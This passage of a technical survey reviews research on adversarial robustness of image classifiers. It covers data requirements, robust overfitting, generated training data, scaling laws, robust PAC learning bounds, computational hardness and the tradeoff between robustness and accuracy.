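Hu and colleagues raised one network's certified accuracy by more than 11 percentage points just by adding synthetic training images, so a shortage of training data may limit robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed this as a partial explanation of adversarial vulnerability. The network they adversarially trained resisted attacks mostly around images it had already seen. It correctly classified almost every attacked CIFAR-10 training image, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images.

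### One example against √d

Schmidt and colleagues compared how many examples standard and robust learning need to separate two classes with normally distributed inputs. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input $x$ is $y\theta$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1, while $\sigma$ is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

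1. The averaged weights equal $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate.
2. After rescaling to length 1, these weights give a new input of class $+1$ an average score of about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. The score varies around this average with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. With one example, the average is about $\sqrt d/\sigma$, which is $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$ standard deviations above zero. This ratio stays the same as $d$ grows, so one example is enough for a low standard error.
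4. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is close to $\epsilon\sqrt d$.
5. The score stays positive only if $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$ exceeds roughly $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, this requires about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, a number that grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The effects of this noise largely cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight.

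In 3,072 dimensions with $\sigma = 4.8$, training on one example gives a standard classification error of about 1%. An adversarial perturbation budget of 0.25 raises the error to about 50%, and training on five examples brings it back below 1%. Robust learning therefore needs about five times as many examples in this case, and that ratio grows without limit as $d$ increases.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning algorithm does much better. If $\theta$ is drawn at random, a learner can form a best estimate $\mu$ of it from the training examples. Given these examples, new inputs from the two classes are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same spread. If no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\mu$ from inputs in the first class and add it to inputs in the second. This makes the two classes look identical, so any classifier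 is wrong half the time on average. The attack works for up to about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ training examples. The same two changes work against every algorithm trained on those examples, so the model also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers.

Because of the logarithm, the lower bound rules out robust learning from one example only above roughly a million dimensions, given a budget of 0.25 and noise that allows 1% standard error from that example. The bound proves that a gap between standard and robust learning can exist, but it does not measure the gap for CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy, and that an algorithm with prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples.

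*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* finds a similar gap for its simplified transformers. They need more labelled examples in the input for robust prediction than for standard prediction to come equally close to the best possible error.

### Data for which the gap disappears

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

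MNIST digits resemble this model because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of an MNIST network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the type of image and the operations built into the network, and success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on photographs.

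Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller number of training images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks instead start to lose robust accuracy on test images, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. On ImageNet at 4/255, further training reduced robust test accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

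The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and came within 0.2 points of the best robust accuracy reached during training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched newer methods that had seemed better. Penalties on large weights and two methods of altering the training images did not improve much on early stopping. Adding images without human labels was the only change that did, raising the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%.

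Wider networks also overfitted but reached higher robust accuracy, so excess parameters are not the main problem. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for well-separated data of good quality, some large networks fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and still do well on attacked new inputs. When there are too few training images, many networks fit them equally well, and long training tends to reach one that is less robust on new images. The Gaussian model explains why robust learning needs more images but not why robust accuracy falls as training continues.

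### Why unlabelled images help

A classifier fails under attack either because it gets the original input wrong or because a permitted change alters its prediction. So

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{standard error} + P(\text{some permitted change alters the prediction}).$$

The second term does not involve the correct label, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) base their method on this kind of decomposition in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. The second term is also larger. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified about 13% of unaltered test images, and attacks caused errors on roughly another 40%.

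Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

They proved that this closes the gap in the Gaussian model. If $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for a standard error of at most one third, adding on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{dn_0}$ unlabelled examples brings the robust error down to 0.1%. Supervised learning needs about the same number of labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

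The procedure tolerates wrong labels because the two classes have opposite means, $\theta$ and $-\theta$. If two thirds of the predicted labels $\tilde y_i$ are right, the average of $\tilde y_i x_i$ contains $\left(\tfrac23-\tfrac13\right)\theta = \tfrac13\theta$. The errors shrink the signal but don't change its direction, and with enough examples most of the noise averages out. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that a single labelled example can be enough. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of randomly wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%.

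Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 55.4%, for the best earlier method without extra data, to 62.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images provided about half the gain. On SVHN at 4/255, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them, so nearly all the benefit came from the images rather than their labels.

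### Images from generative models

The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained the generator only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and labelled its output with an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%. The best earlier networks had reached 57.14% without external data and 65.87% with it.

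*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer generator that produces more realistic images. The table shows the gains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attacks differ in strength between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Work | Extra images | Best earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real, unlabelled | 55.4% | 62.5% |
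| Uesato and colleagues, with a deeper network | 200,000 real, unlabelled | 52.58% | 56.30% |
| Gowal and colleagues | generated | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | generated, more realistic | 66.11% | 70.69% |

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of independent examples, and a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs cannot supply more of those. The 9-point gain therefore suggests that the original images already contained enough information for a more robust network, and that adversarial training had not extracted it. The generator adds assumptions about how images vary, a form of the prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues thought might help. Even crude assumptions can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class and sampled extremely blurry pictures from it. Training on one of these for every four real images raised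 robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

Generators can also help by providing internal representations for classifiers to match. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers this way with a diffusion model, which consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets.

### When more data does harm

Extra images can also make a network less robust. Uesato and colleagues ranked web images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. Using the top 200,000 gave 53.35% robust accuracy, but using the top 500,000 gave 48.99% with the same network. They attributed the drop to the larger share of images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues did improve robust accuracy with 500,000 images, which they selected using a classifier that had an extra class for unrelated images. Robust accuracy also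 fell once the blurry samples made up more than half of each training batch.

Even relevant data can have drawbacks. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that extra training examples can widen the performance gap between a robust model and a standard one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can help a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, hurt it, or hurt it at first and then help. The earlier two-coordinate Gaussian example suggests one reason. Its robust and standard classifiers learn different rules, so the robust one stays less accurate even with unlimited data. These results concern accuracy without an attack, so they do not contradict the gains in robust accuracy.

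### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the benefit of generated images changes with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

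$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines standard and robust performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ fall as the generated images become more realistic. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset.

For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best balance between network size and data. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large. A network with less than a third as many parameters as Wang and colleagues' best one reached 71.59% with the same computation. A larger run reached 73.71%, the top result on the RobustBench leaderboard.

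The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as it took to train the record network.

This is a very long extrapolation, and the plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no term for an irreducible loss. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, already below the minimum of 0.55 to 0.56 given by the formulas with such a term. Recent scores don't show which kind of formula is right, because even the highest are still far below 90%.

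### People looking at the same images

To see whether the plateau reflects a real limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified about 64% of them correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

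They judged 727 of the images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. For example, an attacked horse no longer looked like a horse, so its original label was no longer right, as with Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

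The match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly a coincidence. Three researchers are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network instead of the people. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images, and Gaziv and colleagues' experiments suggest that more of those images might change what people see.

### How much of the shortfall is missing data

More data makes a network robust only if the network is also trained for robustness. Carmon and colleagues also used their 500,000 extra images to train a network in the ordinary way, and it reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. A lack of data therefore does not explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool.

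For adversarially trained networks, data matters much more. Robust accuracy rose by about 13.5 points, from the 57.14% that Gowal and colleagues started from to the 70.69% that Wang and colleagues reached. Most of the gain came from generated images, though other details of training also changed. The best network still fails on 26% of attacked test images. About 7 of those percentage points come from invalid images, which more data should not fix. If the plateau is real, larger networks with more and better images could recover about 16 points, but the formula does not give the gain from data alone. Uesato and colleagues found that with large training sets, their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images, and deeper networks did better. At that stage, robust accuracy is limited by the network's capacity to fit the examples as well as by their number.

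## What can be learned robustly, and at what computational cost

Schmidt and colleagues showed that, for one type of Gaussian data, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Learning theorists usually want guarantees that hold for every data distribution, and two proofs from 2026 show that such guarantees require no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Computation may still be an obstacle, because the examples may determine a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can find.

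### Robust PAC learning

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It considers a family of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. An algorithm learns the family if, given enough random examples from any data distribution, it almost always finds a classifier whose error is within a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the family's best. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in all $2^v$ ways. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts that the upper and lower bounds on this number are both linear in $v$. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, about $v/\alpha$ examples are necessary and sufficient.

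Robust PAC learning counts an input as an error if any permitted change to it makes the classifier mislabel it. The learner still receives unaltered training examples. The obvious algorithm is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in a given family that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training approximates this algorithm.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, showed that this algorithm works if the family's adversarial VC dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of labelled inputs on which the family can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. Linear classifiers (halfspaces) with $d$ inputs have an adversarial VC dimension of $d+1$ for any ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. An attack reduces every example's distance from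 the boundary by the same amount, so the classifiers still can't produce every pattern on more than $d+1$ examples. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result for Gaussian data, because the general bound also has to cover distributions for which ordinary learning needs thousands of examples.

For other families of classifiers, the adversarial VC dimension can be much larger than the ordinary one. Suppose the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each classifier in the family labels a single point $+1$ and all others $-1$. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points $+1$. Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1, and the inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have the correct label $-1$. The classifier that labels $(0,0)$ as $+1$ fails on both inputs, since the attacker can reach $(0,0)$ from either. The classifier for $(0,1)$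 fails only on $(-1,1)$, the one for $(1,0)$ fails only on $(1,-1)$, and the one for $(1,1)$ fails on neither. All four patterns of failure occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. In $d$ dimensions, it is at least $d$.

### Why one classifier can fail where a vote succeeds

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a family with VC dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn robustly if it has to output a classifier from the family. The core of the construction works like this for a training set of size $n$:

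1. Take $3n$ inputs, all with the correct label $+1$, whose sets of permitted changes do not overlap.
2. Each classifier picks $n$ of these inputs and labels one point near each of them $-1$. It labels everything else $+1$. No two classifiers share a $-1$ point.
3. The data come from only $2n$ of the inputs. One classifier has all its $-1$ points near the other $n$ inputs, so its robust error is zero.
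4. After $n$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of the inputs that occur and has to guess the rest. For some choice of the $2n$ inputs, its expected robust error is at least 25%.

Combining such constructions for every $n$ gives a single family for which no number of examples is enough. For each $n$, however, a majority vote of any three classifiers labels every point $+1$ and is perfectly robust, because no two classifiers share a $-1$ point. Theorists call this improper learning because the vote is not itself in the family.

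Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote robustly learns every family with a finite VC dimension $v$, whatever changes the attacker may make. It needs at most about $v v^*/\alpha$ examples, ignoring logarithms. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the family whose predictions form every possible pattern as the input varies. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is similar to $v$, but for other families it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$.

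### The 2026 bounds

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced the required number of examples to order $v/\alpha$, the same as for ordinary learning, when some classifier in the family has zero robust error. The method is bagging, which trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same bound with a different form of bagging. It also proved the optimal bound, of order $v/\alpha^2$, for families in which every classifier makes some robust errors.

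Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote includes one classifier for every subset of the training set, each robustly correct on its own subset. The proof considers $m$ examples and leaves each out in turn:

1. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which the vote fails when trained without them. For each, fix one permitted change that fools the vote.
2. At least half of the subsets that omit the example produce classifiers that this change fools. That is at least a quarter of all subsets.
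3. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that fails on $q/5$ or more of the fixed changes.
4. A family with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most about $(eq/v)^v$ patterns of errors on $q$ points. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from a large share of the subsets.
5. A classifier that fails on a changed example cannot have trained on that example. All the subsets behind the pattern therefore omit the same $q/5$ examples, and only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do that.
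6. These two shares are compatible only if $q \le 60v$.

The expected robust error on a new example is therefore at most $60v/m$. Voting helps because the attacker has to fool half of the classifiers with the same change, rather than tailor a change to a single classifier.

The new bounds do not depend on the number of permitted changes. Older bounds for a single classifier could grow with the logarithm of that number, and Montasser and colleagues had shown that some such growth is unavoidable unless the learner may choose a classifier outside the family. At 8/255, each colour value in an image can take up to 17 values, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 8,700.

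These worst-case guarantees are far too loose for image networks. For linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, $60v$ is about 184,000, so the bound guarantees nothing with the dataset's 50,000 training images. Modern networks have a much larger VC dimension. The theorems also compare the learner with the best classifier in the family, so they are of little use if the family contains no robust one. However, they rule out the claim that robustness always requires extra examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

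Voting can require a lot of computation. Montasser's method calls the robust training procedure about $v^*$ times, and Montasser proved that in general no learner that relies on such calls can succeed with fewer than $v^*$, however many examples it has. In the hard case, there are always two inputs that the true classifier labels differently but that the classifiers obtained so far cannot tell apart. Each of those classifiers gives both inputs the same label, so no combination of them can separate the two. Ordinary learning needs only three calls. When $v^*$ is exponential in $v$, Montasser's method would require training an impractical number of networks, but for many natural families $v^*$ is at most polynomial in $v$.

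Relaxing the goal can also reduce the number of training examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs families of classifiers for which a learner that must choose from the family needs more examples for full robustness than for ordinary learning. The difference disappears if the learner is allowed errors on a small share of the permitted changes to an input.

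### Knowing what the attacker can do

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust, and one example is enough to learn that label, even if the family contains every possible classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) replaced the VC dimension with a measure that depends on both the family and the permitted changes. Robust learning is possible exactly when this measure is finite, and the measure determines the number of examples needed up to logarithmic factors.

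This measure is defined using a graph in which each node is a labelled dataset that some classifier in the family fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets that differ in a single example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input. The learner cannot be right for both datasets joined by an edge. An optimal learner chooses in advance which one to get right at each edge, so that it is not wrong on too many edges for any one dataset.

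Montasser and colleagues also showed that adversarial training can fail because it uses the permitted changes only around training examples. Their example has infinitely many pairs of inputs, each with one positive input, one negative input and a point between the two. For each pair, a coin toss decides which input the attacker can move to the middle point. A learner that knows all the outcomes can label every middle point correctly without any examples. Adversarial training learns the outcome only for pairs in the training set and has to guess the others. This failure requires an infinite VC dimension, so it does not conflict with the 2026 bounds.

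### Rademacher bounds

VC theory ignores the data distribution and the size of a network's weights. Rademacher complexity takes both into account by measuring how well a set of functions $g$ can match random signs $\xi_i = \pm1$ on a sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sup_g \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\, g(z_i)\right].$$

If the functions are the losses of all the classifiers under attack, a low value guarantees similar robust performance on training and test data.

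Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved that an ℓ∞ attack never lowers the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, and that the complexity under attack depends on the input dimension $d$ unless the weights $w$ have a bounded ℓ1 norm. This is because an attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers an example's score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If the weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most $W$, their ℓ1 norm can reach $W\sqrt d$, and the attack adds a term of order $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

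For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is 1.74. If a typical colour value is 0.5, the ordinary complexity is about $27.7\,W/\sqrt n$, so the attack adds only a few per cent. The dimension-dependent term is therefore too small to explain much of the robust generalisation gap in this case.

Yin and colleagues found a dependence on dimension in neural networks too. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that good adversarially trained networks reach roughly 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images, a gap of about 20 percentage points. It also notes that some earlier bounds replaced the loss under attack with an easier substitute, so they do not bound this gap.

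More and colleagues considered all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. For this set, an attack at most doubles the complexity of the squared loss, because taking the highest or lowest value that a function reaches within the attack budget gives another function in the set.

### A task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued that computation could be the reason.

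Their hardness theorem concerns algorithms that use statistical queries. Such an algorithm never looks at individual examples. It submits a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average over the distribution, with a small error. Many standard methods fit this model, including gradient descent, because a gradient is an average over examples. The theorem rests on the following task:

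1. Construct two distributions on a line that have the same first $m$ moments (mean, variance and so on) as a standard normal distribution, but concentrate on separate sets of points about $1/\sqrt m$ apart.
2. Choose $k$ hidden perpendicular directions in a $d$-dimensional space. Inputs of one class follow the first distribution along each hidden direction, and inputs of the other class follow the second. Along all other directions, both classes are standard normal.
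3. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes, which are about $\sqrt{k/m}$ apart. With $k$ much larger than $m$, the classifier withstands large changes.
4. A query reveals almost nothing unless it happens to fit the hidden directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular ways to choose them, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are extremely small.
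5. Add one more coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can now read off the label, but an attacker with a budget above $\rho$ can overwrite it.

Ordinary learning is easy on this task, and on the order of $d$ examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier. Yet an efficient statistical-query algorithm cannot achieve robust accuracy much better than guessing. The extra coordinate is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The data also contain robust features, but computational limits prevent the algorithm from learning them.

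Bubeck and colleagues also argued that a shortage of data is probably not the obstacle. If a robust classifier exists for every distribution that might have produced the data, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible distributions. When a generative network with $p$ weights and $\ell$ layers produces each class, this is about $p\ell$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. That is much smaller than an exponential number, but for a generator with 10 million weights and 20 layers it is already about 200 million.

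### Cryptographic versions

The theorem leaves open whether an algorithm that looks at individual examples could succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A robust classifier for the task does exist, and it tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs.

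A pseudorandom function can be used to build a task where a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn. Anyone with the secret key can compute the function quickly, but without the key its outputs look random. Each input contains a random string $r$, stored in an error-correcting code so that small changes cannot destroy it. The label is the function's one-bit output on $r$, and the input also contains an unprotected copy of the label. A classifier with the key can decode $r$ and compute the label robustly. A learner without the key can read the unprotected copy, but an attacker can flip it. To learn a robust classifier, the learner would have to predict the function's output on new strings, which would break the function's security.

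Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, showed that tasks of this kind can be constructed from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and are the minimal assumption of most cryptography. They also proved a converse, that if an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields one-way functions. They call this a win-win result because either efficient robust learning succeeds or cryptographers gain a new source of hardness. The paper also constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists but none can run efficiently.

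### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers show where efficient robust learning is possible. If some halfspace classifies every training example correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, the learner can find one by solving

$$\min_{w,b}\;\|w\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Minimising $\|w\|_1$ subject to $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$ for every training example $(x_i, y_i)$ gives the halfspace with the largest safe distance in the ℓ∞ norm, because every example is at least $1/\|w\|_1$ from the boundary. This is a linear programme, so it can be solved efficiently. Together with Cullina and colleagues' bound on the number of examples needed, this means halfspaces are efficiently learnable under attack whenever one of them has zero robust error.

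Wrong labels can make learning a robust halfspace much harder. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel et al., 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for the case where labels are flipped at random. If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, finding the best halfspace is NP-hard even without an attacker. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) proves that approximate solutions are harder to find for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2.

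### When hardness limits the attacker

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking a cryptographic assumption. This resembles a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If genuine inputs carry signatures, a classifier can detect a changed input unless the attacker forges a new signature.

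Photographs do not normally carry signatures, and ordinary image networks have no comparable protection. Athalye and colleagues broke defences that had hindered only one type of attack. The kind of protection Garg and colleagues describe would require proof that every efficient attack fails.

### Whether natural tasks are hard in this way

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is computationally hard on natural distributions. They consider the question difficult because there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images. The constructions above were all designed to hide the robust pattern. Nothing suggests that a cat's shape is as well hidden in a photograph as a message is in a cipher, and human vision extracts the shape quickly.

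Experiments with trained networks are also evidence against the strongest version of the thesis. In these constructions, efficient robust learning algorithms do little better than guessing. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does far better than guessing, so computational hardness cannot explain why ordinary training produces such fragile networks.

Computational hardness could still account for some of the failures that remain after adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws suggest that current methods need a lot of compute to achieve robustness, but they cannot show that every method would need as much. Good evidence for hardness would be a proof that any efficient robust learner for a realistic model of images could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Such a proof might not need cryptographic assumptions, since *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*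 (2025) derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness when the number of examples is also limited.

Experiments could give weaker evidence. Researchers could generate images from a known program for which they can write down an efficient robust classifier, then train networks on unlimited data with increasing computation. If many different training methods produced networks that remained far less robust than the known classifier, hardness would become a more plausible explanation. If a single efficient method matched the classifier's robustness, that would rule out hardness for that task.

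## Whether robustness and accuracy are in tension

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10. It classified 92.20% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 79.57% after adversarial training at 8/255.

This loss could arise in three ways. If the data distribution allows no classifier to be both accurate and robust, nothing can remove the loss. If such a classifier exists but lies outside the family searched during training, a richer family can remove the loss. If the family contains such a classifier but training fails to find it, better training methods or more data can remove the loss.

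### A distribution with a built-in conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\eta$ is about 0.054, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

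An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can shift every weak feature towards the other class. The average of the weak features then has mean $-\eta y$, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to 0.13%. The attack is too small to change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has both standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

To see why no classifier can do much better on both counts, let $v$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature is right, and $u$ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Its standard error is

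$$\delta = 0.05\,u + 0.95\,v.$$

After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it is right on the attacked input as often as it is wrong on the unaltered one. The same holds with "right" and "wrong" exchanged, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 0.95\,u + 0.05\,v \;\le\; 19\,\delta.$$

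A classifier with a standard error of 1% can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a standard error of 4% at most 76%. At 5% the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves.

The cap applies to every classifier, however much data or computation is used to train it. The training method determines whether a classifier favors standard or robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and reaches 95% on both.

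Photographs may differ from the constructed data, in which the attack makes nearly all the evidence favour the other class and the label stays the same only by definition. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that people do not notice the changes a typical attack makes to an image, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of standard accuracy could still conflict with robustness.

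### Standard error and closeness to the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave an exact form of the split that explained why unlabelled images help:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attacker's budget of the decision boundary.

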